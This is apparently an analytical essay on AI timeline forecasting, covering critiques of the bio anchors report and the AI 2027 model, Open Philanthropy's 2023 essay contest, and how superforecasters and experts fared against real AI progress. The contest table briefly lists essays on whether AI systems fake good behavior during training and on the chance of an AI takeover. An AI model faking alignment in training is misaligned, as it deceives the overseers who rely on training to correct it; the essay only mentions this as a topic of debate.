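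Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky that he used bio anchors to set rough bounds on the date, not to pinpoint it. Scott Alexander offered a more limited defense of the report. He assumed that natural and artificial devices usually differ in efficiency by no more than a few factors of ten, and that computing power drives progress fairly reliably. He wrote that, on those assumptions, he did "not make an update of literally zero" after reading the report.

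The size of the efficiency gap therefore matters a great deal. If training compute, adjusted for better algorithms, grows 3.6-fold a year, a thousandfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by about five and a half years. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, the same error moves the date by about three years. If Alexander is right about the gap, bio anchors could be quite wrong about the brain and still give a useful date. But the error could be any size if Yudkowsky is right, and widening the range of inputs by a few factors of ten wouldn't fix it.

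A former Open Philanthropy grantee who defends compute-based forecasting shares some of this worry. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he writes that the main support for the claim that the gap between natural and human-made devices is roughly constant is an eight-page document. He suggests comparing more devices, deciding in advance which measures count, and repeating the comparison with the technology of 1950 or 2000. He doesn't blame Open Philanthropy for not doing this, because he thinks Davidson's takeoff model was a better use of time. Still, Yudkowsky had challenged an assumption that researchers could have tested, and the next model kept Cotra's compute requirement.

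Another participant objected more generally that a weak argument for 2050 should hardly move anyone, because equally weak arguments could be found for any other year. The former grantee answered that in 2020 people had almost nothing else to go on, so even a shaky argument with some connection to reality could reasonably change their minds a lot. That answer supports using bio anchors as a starting point, but it applies less to someone who already had other reasons to expect an earlier date.

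Yudkowsky believes his essay had "roughly zero impact" on Open Philanthropy, and there is little evidence that he is wrong. Cotra's 2022 update went in the direction he wanted, but partly because she had come to rely more on compute, not less. However, Davidson sought his feedback on the takeoff model, so Open Philanthropy's researchers were still listening to him.

Yudkowsky says the right answer in 2020 was "I don't know", and that if pressed he would have called Cotra's timelines too long. One participant replied that Yudkowsky had implied dates of his own, including in a half-joking 2017 bet, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by January 2030. This participant calculated that Cotra's forecast would prove closer than Yudkowsky's if AI capable of replacing humanity arrives after 2037. The participant put the chance that it arrives by then at about 55%, which made Yudkowsky only slightly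 more likely to be closer.

The forecasters may have missed some useful criticism from Yudkowsky. He thought the title *AI 2027* sacrificed credibility, but he didn't complain because he expected no effect. Kokotajlo responded that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early on to get his advice and would probably have chosen another title if he had objected. Yudkowsky accepted that he might have made a mistake.

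### A check on Karnofsky's synthesis

The volunteers who reviewed Karnofsky's essay in 2022 for the Training for Good challenge were much friendlier. They compared his forecast with the survey of AI researchers, bio anchors and the semi-informative priors, and concluded that he had read all three accurately and that his own probabilities were reasonable.

Their check was too rough to confirm Karnofsky's median. They fitted curves to each source's probabilities for 2036 and 2100 and used them to estimate the probability by 2060. The results ranged from 11% to 42%, all below Karnofsky's 50%. Cotra's own forecast was 50% by 2050, but the curves fitted to it reached only about 40% by 2060. Much of the apparent gap between Karnofsky and his sources therefore came from the curves.

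The team asked Karnofsky to state how much weight he gave each source, to define transformative AI more precisely, and to use more research from outside Open Philanthropy, which had produced six of the nine pieces he used. It didn't investigate whether other sources would have changed his forecast or test the assumptions inside bio anchors. Readers could learn from this exercise that Karnofsky had summarized his sources fairly, but they would learn little about whether those sources were reliable.

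Karnofsky made one change in response, adding a footnote to explain why one of the reports, a study of past AI forecasts, had not gone to outside reviewers. He never published his weights, which would have been a more useful change.

### The 2023 AI Worldviews Contest

Open Philanthropy also paid for criticism of its views on AI, though it hadn't originally planned to. The FTX Future Fund had announced a competition for essays that challenged its own assumptions about AI, and then FTX collapsed. Ten days after the bankruptcy filing, Schukraft (2022) wrote in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the competition would probably not go ahead. Open Philanthropy would run a smaller one with different judges, partly so that people who had already started their essays wouldn't have wasted their effort.

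It received 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named six winners, who shared $225,000.

| Winners | Prize | Main argument | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | $50,000 | Interest rates show that markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years | Longer timelines |
| Quintin Pope | $50,000 | Human evolution gives no reason to expect AI's abilities to leap ahead of its safety | Lower risk |
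| David Wheaton | $37,500 | AI systems are unlikely to fake good behavior during training | Lower risk |
| Zach Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Historical comparisons can supply a starting estimate of the chance of an AI takeover or catastrophe | Mostly lower risk |
| Michael Cohen | $25,000 | AI that learns by imitating people is probably safe | Lower risk |
| Alex Bates | $25,000 | Allowing for uncertainty in each step of the risk argument makes low-risk futures the most common | Lower risk |

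Halperin and colleagues wrote the only winning essay mainly about timelines. They argue that investors would save less now if they expected AI to make everyone rich soon, because they would need the money less later, or if they expected AI to kill everyone. Either belief should push up long-term interest rates after inflation, and rates were not high enough to suggest that many investors held either belief. A reader who expects AI soon can reply that investors are wrong, but then has to explain why so few people have profited from the mistake.

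Bates's argument depends on the difference between an average and a typical case. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 1%, and a 10% chance that it is 60%. The average risk is 6.9%, but the true risk is most likely 1%. This doesn't make the average wrong, and someone deciding how much to spend on safety should probably still use it.

Yudkowsky later said the contest had predictably given all its money to people arguing for longer timelines or lower risk. He was essentially right about the direction of the winning essays. The separate prize for the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament fits this pattern, because its superforecasters were much less worried about AI than specialists were. Schukraft called the tournament results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

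Open Philanthropy responded that the best challenges to its views would naturally be more skeptical of AI risk than it was. That answer is incomplete, because the organization's most famous report had put transformative AI around 2050, and a strong argument for 2030 would also have challenged its views.

The winners alone can't show whether the judges were biased, because that depends on the other entries. If strong entries were evenly split between arguing for more and less concern about AI, and the judges ignored which side an entry took, the chance that all six winners would argue for less concern was 1 in 64. If four in five strong entries argued for less concern, the chance was about one in four. Someone could test Yudkowsky's claim by sorting the 135 entries by side and having people outside Open Philanthropy rate their quality.

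He also said reality had turned out to lie in the opposite direction. This looks increasingly true of timelines, but five of the six essays were about risk, and fast progress alone doesn't show whether advanced AI will be dangerous.

One of his opponents in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* stressed that Open Philanthropy wouldn't have run the contest if FTX hadn't started one first, and had the impression that Open Philanthropy wasn't excited about the entries. The 2022 announcement supports the first point. That point makes the contest weaker evidence of a plan to collect a certain kind of criticism, but it doesn't explain why those six entries won.

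In its announcement, Open Philanthropy didn't name any estimate that the essays had changed. It said that the judges didn't endorse every conclusion and had liked some entries for clearly stating a view they rejected. When asked later, it said that the winning essays, taken together, hadn't moved the judges' views much. Commenters complained that they couldn't tell which arguments had persuaded anyone.

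Cohen had suggested a remedy before the contest opened, in a comment under Schukraft's first announcement. Anonymous reviewers would send their assessments to the entrants, who could reply before the judges decided. Another commenter wanted several judges from outside effective altruism, to test whether the movement had become an echo chamber. Readers would have learned far more from published reviews and replies than they did from the list of prizes.

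### titotal and the AI 2027 model

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) was the most detailed outside check of any timeline model. It examined the code and written method behind AI 2027's forecast of a superhuman coder. A computational physicist who writes as titotal did the work in his spare time and posted it in June 2025, eleven weeks after the scenario came out.

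He mainly criticized the curve for AI's time horizon, for which Lifland and Jurkovic used an 80% success rate, not 50%. They started the curve at 15 minutes and assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months. They gave roughly equal weight to an exponential version, in which every doubling takes the same time, and a "superexponential" version, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

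That small change has a large effect. The first n doublings together take

45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months.

The total never exceeds 45 months, however large n becomes. AI's time horizon therefore doubles infinitely many times in less than four years and becomes infinite.

| Months from the start | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 4 hours | 7 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours, about five working years |
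| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

The superexponential curve also hides disagreement about what a superhuman coder must be able to do. Lifland required a time horizon of ten years, and Jurkovic required six weeks. This 80-fold difference separates their dates by about 28 months on the exponential curve but by less than eight months on the superexponential one.

When someone changed the code's starting value for how long AI can work from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The most likely date therefore depends much more on the shape of the curve than on what AI can do.

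titotal found little support for that shape. The forecasters argued, for example, that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be easier than going from one-hour to one-week tasks. He doubted this, because training data contains many more examples of short tasks. He also noted that they had treated the 10% as certain, although it was one of the most important numbers in the model.

The model also matched past data poorly. It added to both curves a second acceleration, from AI helping with AI research, so even the "exponential" curve grew faster than exponentially. When titotal ran the model backward, it implied that AI research in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools was 3% to 30%.

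METR had measured only 11 systems, which was part of the difficulty. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched about equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves, each defensible with a plausible story about which measurements to ignore. Their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from within a year to never.

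titotal thought the forecasters' preferred method was no better. It was supposed to begin by estimating when AI would match the best humans on METR's RE-Bench tasks. The forecasters fitted a curve to past scores, assuming a maximum well above the best human score. But the simulation used date ranges that each forecaster entered by hand instead of the date from that curve, and Lifland's range extended four years beyond the one from the curve. titotal first called the write-up false on this point, then withdrew the word when he found the ranges in one of its tables. He still thought most readers would believe the curve had produced the forecast.

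A graph that members of the team had shared as AI 2027's prediction didn't come from the model either. Lifland confirmed that it was only meant to give a rough idea. People had been comparing new AI systems with this graph, but a good match was not evidence that the model was right.

In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi praised the depth of titotal's critique and his decision to let the forecasters check it first. Another response, *The practical value of flawed models*, accepted many of titotal's technical points but defended the use of imperfect models. Its author had once explored the same code and set the chance of the superexponential curve to about zero because the curve looked suspicious, but had missed how strangely it behaved and several of the other problems.

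### What the forecasters changed

Lifland and Kokotajlo answered within hours. They thanked titotal, promised corrections and gave him $500 under a program that paid for useful criticism. At first they said his points wouldn't significantly move their overall median, but Lifland later edited the comment to say the points plausibly could.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) reports that fixing one bug titotal had found, in how the model estimated the speed-up from AI research tools, made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. The group also corrected problems that another critic, Peter Johnson, had pointed out, and made a few small improvements of its own. Together, these changes moved the median from the time-horizon method, using Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of a superhuman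 coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

AI Futures Project also dropped one argument for the superexponential curve and agreed it should have compared the model with past data before publication. With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve fit past data much better, but the exponential one fit worse. The group admitted the improvement was lucky, because it hadn't tested the fit beforehand.

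It kept the curve and now thinks it should have given the curve more weight. Its main argument depends on measuring a task by how long a person needs to do it. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and the horizon can only reach infinity in a finite time if its doublings get faster.

titotal had called the idea of an infinite time horizon unreasonable, since a person with unlimited time could accomplish an enormous amount. Part of this dispute is about definitions. But even if the group is right about the destination, its argument doesn't show when the doublings start to speed up, or that each should take 10% less time than the last. Those choices largely determine whether the curve gives a date in the 2020s or much later.

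AI Futures Project and titotal also disagreed about whether to publish such a model. He objected to people basing life decisions on "shoddy toy models" and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. AI Futures Project replied that a person deciding whether to go to law school has to make some guess about AI, and that ignoring the question amounts to assuming that AGI is far away. This is a fair defense of making a forecast, but a weaker defense of giving readers an elaborate one whose most important assumption had barely been tested.

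The December 2025 model's date was about five years later than the old superexponential curve's. AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to the smaller speed-up it now expects from partly automated research. The expected speed-up shrank partly because of the bug that titotal found and partly because the old model had wrongly assumed that better algorithms don't get harder to find. Slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and changes to various other inputs each added about a year.

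The new model keeps a superexponential curve but lets users switch to an exponential one. With Kokotajlo's inputs, switching to the exponential curve delays the forecast date for full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. If he also assumes that the time horizon doubles every four months, as it has more recently, the date is 2030.

New evidence then moved the forecasts the other way. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's latest measurements had shown faster progress than the two forecasters expected. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought necessary for full coding automation from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Checks like titotal's can't verify that judgment.

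By August 2026, AI Futures Project was saying its time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knew which time horizon would be enough to automate coding, and disagreement over the superexponential curve could lead to vastly different dates. titotal had made much the same complaint fourteen months earlier. AI Futures Project now gives more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

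In the simple version of the new method, the extra speed from AI doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimates that programmers at AI companies now work twice as fast with AI, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to working 20 times as fast. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If programmers were only 1.2 times as fast today, it would take about 33 months.

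Kokotajlo was struck that this method, the time-horizon method and a third based on AI companies' revenue "independently" gave nearly the same date. The methods use different data, so their agreement is some evidence for that date. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and the methods share much of the rest of the model. AI Futures Project concedes that its members may have unconsciously picked inputs that confirmed their views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple version of the model before he set his inputs for the full version.

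In November, the group moved its dates sharply earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. If METR is right, AI's speedup of research is about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of the forecasters now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. Previously, Kokotajlo had expected it soonest, giving a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

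titotal was right that the 2025 model didn't justify its dates, and the scenario may still turn out to be close. Readers who rejected short timelines because of the bugs would have made a mistake, and so would readers who now treat fast progress as proof that the original model was sound. The new forecast also leans heavily on a single estimate by METR, which itself considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate plausible.

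### Academic critics

In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known academic alternative to AI 2027. They don't analyze AI 2027's code. They argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because inventing a method is only the first step. Companies must turn it into reliable products, and then people and institutions must reorganize their work around them. Safety rules and the need to learn from real use slow this down, especially where mistakes have serious consequences.

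This challenges the assumption that an AI with the right abilities will quickly transform the economy. It is a weaker objection to a forecast of when AI will automate coding inside a single AI company, because the company can adopt its own tools immediately. But it still applies if AI research depends on slow experiments or information from the outside world.

AI Futures Project published a lengthy rebuttal in July 2025, and members of the two groups later wrote a joint article about where they agreed. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology. Their main disagreement is therefore about whether strong AGI is coming soon, which the argument about slow adoption can't settle on its own.

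Thorstad, one of the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, argues in *Philosophical Studies* that AI could improve itself at an ever-increasing rate only under implausible assumptions about growth. Researchers in many fields need more and more effort to find each new idea, and a process can't run faster than its slowest essential step. He had worked on the subject at an institute with Open Philanthropy funding, so in his case the funder helped support a critic.

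Davidson's takeoff model already included diminishing returns to research, so Thorstad's objection wasn't new to every forecaster. But the first AI 2027 model left them out, an assumption AI Futures Project says it hadn't realized it was making. The correction moved the model in the direction Thorstad's argument implies, although nothing shows that his paper caused the change.

### Would journal peer review have done better?

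A journal editor chooses the referees, usually hides their names from the author, and can refuse to publish the paper until the author deals with their objections. Nobody had that power over the network's reports. Open Philanthropy picked its own reviewers and contest judges, and the AI 2027 team could decide which of titotal's objections to accept.

In other respects, titotal did more than most referees would. He rebuilt the curves, ran the model backward and compared the program with its description, whereas referees often have a few weeks and may never run an author's code. The AI 2027 team says hundreds of people commented on drafts of the scenario, though some saw only parts of it. None of them caught the bug, so in this case one skilled and persistent critic was more useful than a large group of readers.

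His criticism came too late for much of the audience, because almost a million people had visited the AI 2027 website within a few weeks of its release. A referee who found the bug could have made the team correct the median before publication. But journal review might have taken a year, and by then a forecast about 2027 would have been much less useful. A faster option would be to pay two or three modelers from outside the network to run the code before release, have someone outside the team choose them, and publish their reports alongside the forecast.

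## How have forecasts from outside the network compared?

Forecasters outside the network offer the best check on a bias that everyone inside it might share. Thousands of them, including machine-learning researchers, users of prediction websites and superforecasters, have given dates or probabilities for advanced AI. But most did so because Open Philanthropy, or an organization it supported, asked them to.

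| Forecast | Who answered | Open Philanthropy's part |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys, 2016 to 2023 | Published machine-learning researchers | Supported AI Impacts for years |
| Metaculus tournament on AI progress | Users of the website | Commissioned it in 2019 |
| Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts, 2021 | Forecasters on Hypermind | Paid for them |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 89 superforecasters and 80 experts | Funded the institute that ran it and awarded a prize for the write-up |
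| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, since 2025 | 339 experts, at the start | Paid for the panel |
| Long-term interest rates | Investors | None, apart from a prize for an essay that interpreted them |

A tournament's sponsor can influence the choice of questions, even if it can't easily control how hundreds of strangers answer them. The Forecasting Research Institute left a question about engineered pathogens out of its 2022 tournament because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information. Participants answered it in a separate survey afterward, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up several of the results with the institute. The example shows that funders could have changed the AI questions too, though there is no sign that they did.

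### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, AI Impacts and several academics asked people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The 352 who replied gave a 50% chance by 2061. The 738 who replied in 2022 put that date at about 2060, and the 2,778 who replied to a larger survey a year later put it at 2047.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the surveyed researchers had learned something or were following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. Habit can't be the whole explanation, because researchers in 2016 placed it 45 years ahead. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so a real change of mind is plausible, but it's hard to be sure because different people answered each time.

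*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers surveyed in both 2016 and late 2019 gave much the same forecasts for human-level AI each time. Yet the researchers surveyed in 2019 expected many specific achievements sooner than those surveyed in 2016 had. If they had based their forecasts for human-level AI on when they expected these achievements, those forecasts should have moved earlier too.

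The wording of AI Impacts' question affects the forecasts more than the year it was asked. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines could fully automate every occupation and others when machines could do every task. The median for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than the median for tasks, even though a machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. The gap was about as large in 2016. Researchers also tend to give later forecasts when asked for the probability for a given year than when asked for the year in which the probability reaches a given level.

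A critic who thinks the network expects AI too soon can therefore cite 2116, and a defender can cite 2047 from the same survey, depending on which question wording they choose. Neither date is a settled belief among the researchers, most of whom probably had no firm date in mind until someone asked.

A separate survey by Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, suggests that the link between AI Impacts and Open Philanthropy didn't affect the answers to the first AI Impacts survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on that survey, notes that Walsh's median differed from its own by very little. The difference was much smaller than the one within the AI Impacts sample between Asian respondents, who expected machines to outperform humans in about 30 years, and North American respondents, who expected it in about 74.

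The same report suggested using the respondents' shorter-term forecasts to check how reliable the respondents were. They had expected AI to write a passable high-school essay by about 2026, but ChatGPT could do that in 2022.

### Paying outsiders to predict benchmarks

The Metaculus tournament gave forecasters prizes for accuracy. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasts showed no overall tendency to be too high or too low. But Metaculus users underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the value of technology companies, but this could have been due to chance.

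This could mean that AI improves on tests faster than it affects the world. Prieto is cautious about this interpretation because some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers in any six-month period depends on conference deadlines. Most of the forecasts also resolved before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

The users weren't very accurate overall. On Metaculus's scale, a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the possible answers scores zero. The tournament average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. A mix of Metaculus's top forecasters and AI safety specialists averaged 1.77 on an earlier set of AI questions. That set had only 11 questions, which may have been easier, so the higher score is weak evidence that people closer to the network forecast better.

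In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt had forecasters on Hypermind predict the best scores that AI would reach on four benchmarks. For June 2022, they expected about 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but the best score was 50%, a level they had not expected until 2025. On MMLU, which consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, they expected 57% and the result was 68%. They overestimated how quickly image-recognition systems would become harder to fool.

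Such surprises influenced people inside the network. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra writes that she would probably have deferred to superforecasters about particular near-term achievements. Progress on some benchmarks was "notably faster than what forecasters predicted", and she gave this as one reason for moving her date earlier, though she wasn't sure how much weight it deserved. If she had forecasts like Steinhardt's in mind, Open Philanthropy had funded evidence against the date in its own best-known report.

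Cotra also said that for two years people had constantly told her that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short. Yet she thought almost everyone in the world, including most economists and machine-learning researchers, would have called them too short. She admitted that she was less curious about these people's objections than she should be.

### The persuasion tournament

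The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Participants made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams and revised them. They could win prizes for reasoning that helped others. The experts specialized in AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. Some worked in fields that the network helps to fund, so the superforecasters are more clearly outsiders.

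By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
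| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The average was 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. Both groups were badly surprised, the superforecasters more so.

Yet the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both had expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. For example, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. People who generally expect technology to improve quickly will therefore seem more accurate on questions about AI than on questions about hydrogen.

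Individual participants in both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public, but they didn't beat a simple formula that extended the existing trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat the formula. The formula did well partly because most of the things the institute asked about changed slowly or not at all.

### The price of the largest training run

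The tournament also included questions that match some of the inputs to bio anchors. Hadshar compared the superforecasters' answers with Cotra's in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. In 2020, Cotra had assumed that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion, which required spending to double about every six months. The superforecasters, who had two more years of evidence, gave a median of $35 million for the most expensive run of 2024.

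The superforecasters' predictions about training costs proved wrong almost immediately. In 2022, they gave only about a 5% chance that the largest training run of 2024 would cost more than $70 million. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* cites an Epoch estimate that training GPT-4 in 2022 cost about $50 million. In mid-2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models cost around $100 million and that some then in training cost closer to $1 billion.

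Cotra's figure was therefore much closer, and may have been about right. Astral Codex Ten also counts her spending forecast among the successes of bio anchors. She deserves slightly less credit for it because in 2022, after technology shares had fallen, she said a billion-dollar training run by 2025 seemed a little less likely than before.

The superforecasters' mistake would have grown with time. Hadshar calculates that their forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending doubles every 8.4 years. At that rate, it would double about 3.1 times over those 26 years, and the largest run of 2050 would cost about $300 million.

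Some of the superforecasters' reasons were sensible. One team noted that costs seemed to have stayed around $10 million for several years. Others noted that technology companies were cutting budgets and that the supply of training text was limited. A commenter on *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* defended them by noting that they answered before ChatGPT and Microsoft's largest investment in OpenAI. A critic replied that Microsoft had already put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, about half of it in computing power. Only about 31 of the 89 superforecasters answered the question, and they may not have spent long on it because it was one of many.

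The outsiders forecast algorithmic progress better than Cotra did. They expected the compute needed for a given level of image recognition to halve every 1.6 years. That was slower than Epoch's later estimate for language models, but closer to it than Cotra's assumption, which caused more of the error in her date than any other input. The comparison isn't quite fair to her, because she deliberately assumed that broad abilities would improve more slowly than a narrow task such as image recognition.

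Hadshar then put all the superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model, leaving her estimate of the compute requirement unchanged, and the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. Almost all of that change came from the superforecasters expecting spending to grow more slowly and the price of computing to fall more slowly than Cotra did. Using these outside forecasts to correct the network's model in 2022 would have moved its median about 40 years later, which now looks like the wrong direction.

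The superforecasters' own expectations were later still. They gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, and a less than 4% chance of AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. Cotra's model gives about 35% by 2070 with their inputs, so most of them evidently didn't believe the model. Their answers also weren't fully consistent. About 26% gave AGI by 2070 a chance of 50% or more, but about 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. Two extra years can't explain that difference, which suggests that many of them weren't firmly committed to these long-range views.

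### What the expert panel adds

The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, whom it questions roughly once a month. Because the same people answer each time, a change in the panel's results is more likely than a change between AI Impacts surveys to mean that people have changed their minds.

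The panel's experts increasingly see AI as the most important technology of the century, but they don't expect disaster soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that in the ninth wave of questions, they gave a catastrophe involving AI a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity a 0.35% and 5% chance by the same years, and superforecasters gave it 0.01% and 0.73%. The two projects used different samples, and perhaps different definitions, so the lower figure for 2050 doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

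In 2026, the institute's chief executive wrote that most forecasters so far seemed to be substantially underestimating the progress of AI's capabilities, and that typical experts and superforecasters had underwhelmed him on such questions. There were exceptions, including studies of how much AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks. He thought the evidence was less clear about forecasts of adoption, risk and AI's effects on society, which the panel is supposed to test over the next few years.

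He had also been somewhat surprised by how few experts in AI companies and policy predicted the sort of transformation that company leaders and AI safety researchers talk about. This made it hard to compare the two schools of thought, so he planned to recruit more people who expect a transformation. That would make the comparison fairer, but many of the new recruits would probably come from the network or people close to it. The average for the whole panel would then no longer be an outside forecast, so readers will need to see the new recruits' answers separately.

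### Forecasts that the funder didn't pay for

Economists who forecast AI's effects usually estimate how much it will change the economy, rather than when advanced AI will arrive. Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.7% in total over ten years. In 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that it could raise world output by 7% over a similar period. Productivity and world output are different measures, but the disagreement is large, and reliance on bio anchors doesn't explain it.

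Both estimates assume AI that can take over part of existing work, much like the systems of the time. They forecast what happens if transformative AI doesn't arrive within the decade, so they can't be used to estimate how likely it is to arrive. They will still be useful as a test, because if productivity grows far faster than Acemoglu expected, either companies have adopted AI unusually quickly or it can do much more than he assumed.

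Investors are outsiders with a strong incentive to be right. One of the winning essays in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest argued that long-term interest rates implied few investors expected AI to transform the economy within thirty years. But rates also depend on inflation, government borrowing and much else, so it is hard to tell from them what investors believed about AI.

Share prices give a clearer result on a narrower question, the demand for AI chips. Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI, and its share price rose more than tenfold between October 2022 and October 2025. If investors in 2022 had known how much companies would soon spend on AI, they would have bid the price up then. Investors therefore underestimated that demand at about the same time as superforecasters underestimated the cost of training runs, even though no philanthropist had asked investors for a forecast.

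### The record by late 2026

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialized AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind. Nobody yet knows how well this ability carries over to unusual questions, such as what would happen if a government adopted a certain policy. Questions about transformative AI are very unusual, so this uncertainty limits what AI forecasters can contribute to them.

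In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts for the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were the only group that had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly, since what they promised in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

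Todd works on AI within the network and chose which predictions to score, so his ranking isn't neutral. But it agrees with the tournament's results on benchmarks, and he marked down his own predictions too. In March 2025, critics accused him of believing company hype because he argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. The figures he gave then for AI's abilities at the end of 2026 proved too low.

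People in the network have also predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027* described 2025 in detail, and its authors later found that progress had been somewhat slower than in their scenario. Their review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, calculates that if progress continued at that pace, the period of very rapid improvement would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The authors have since moved their dates earlier again.

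On the questions settled so far, the network has forecast AI's capabilities more accurately than superforecasters, and Cotra has forecast spending much more accurately than they have. The network has no clear lead over AI company leaders, who have private information and products to sell. The results also don't show that its members are better forecasters in general, since nobody has tested them on subjects like hydrogen.

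### From benchmark scores to arrival dates

If the four AI results in the tournament were independent, one could multiply each group's probabilities together. All four results would then be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', and a reader who had trusted the two groups equally would now trust the experts much more.

But the results weren't independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models drove all of them. If they amount to a single test, the right figure is closer to the fourth root of 65, or about 2.8. A reader who began with even odds would then give the experts a 74% chance of having the better model of AI progress. The effective number of tests is probably between one and four, and closer to one.

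A forecaster could predict every AI benchmark correctly and still get the date of transformative AI wrong by misjudging whether companies will rely on AI for work that nobody can easily check, or whether governments will let them. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their views about humanity's long-term risks, so accuracy didn't indicate whether the more worried or the less worried participants were right.

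The errors do undermine the argument that AGI will arrive late because training budgets will stay small, but not the argument that it will arrive late because businesses and laws change slowly. The superforecasters gave explosive economic growth a much lower probability than AGI, which suggests that many of them relied at least partly on the second argument.

The next large group of tournament questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave 1% and AI experts 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence. So if 2030 passes without major AI developments, the argument about long timelines will be roughly where it is now.

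### Did the outsiders make the same mistake?

Forecasts of AI's capabilities have mostly erred in the same direction. Hypermind's forecasters in 2021, Metaculus users, superforecasters and AI experts all expected lower benchmark scores than AI achieved. If their errors had been independent, some of these groups should have guessed too high.

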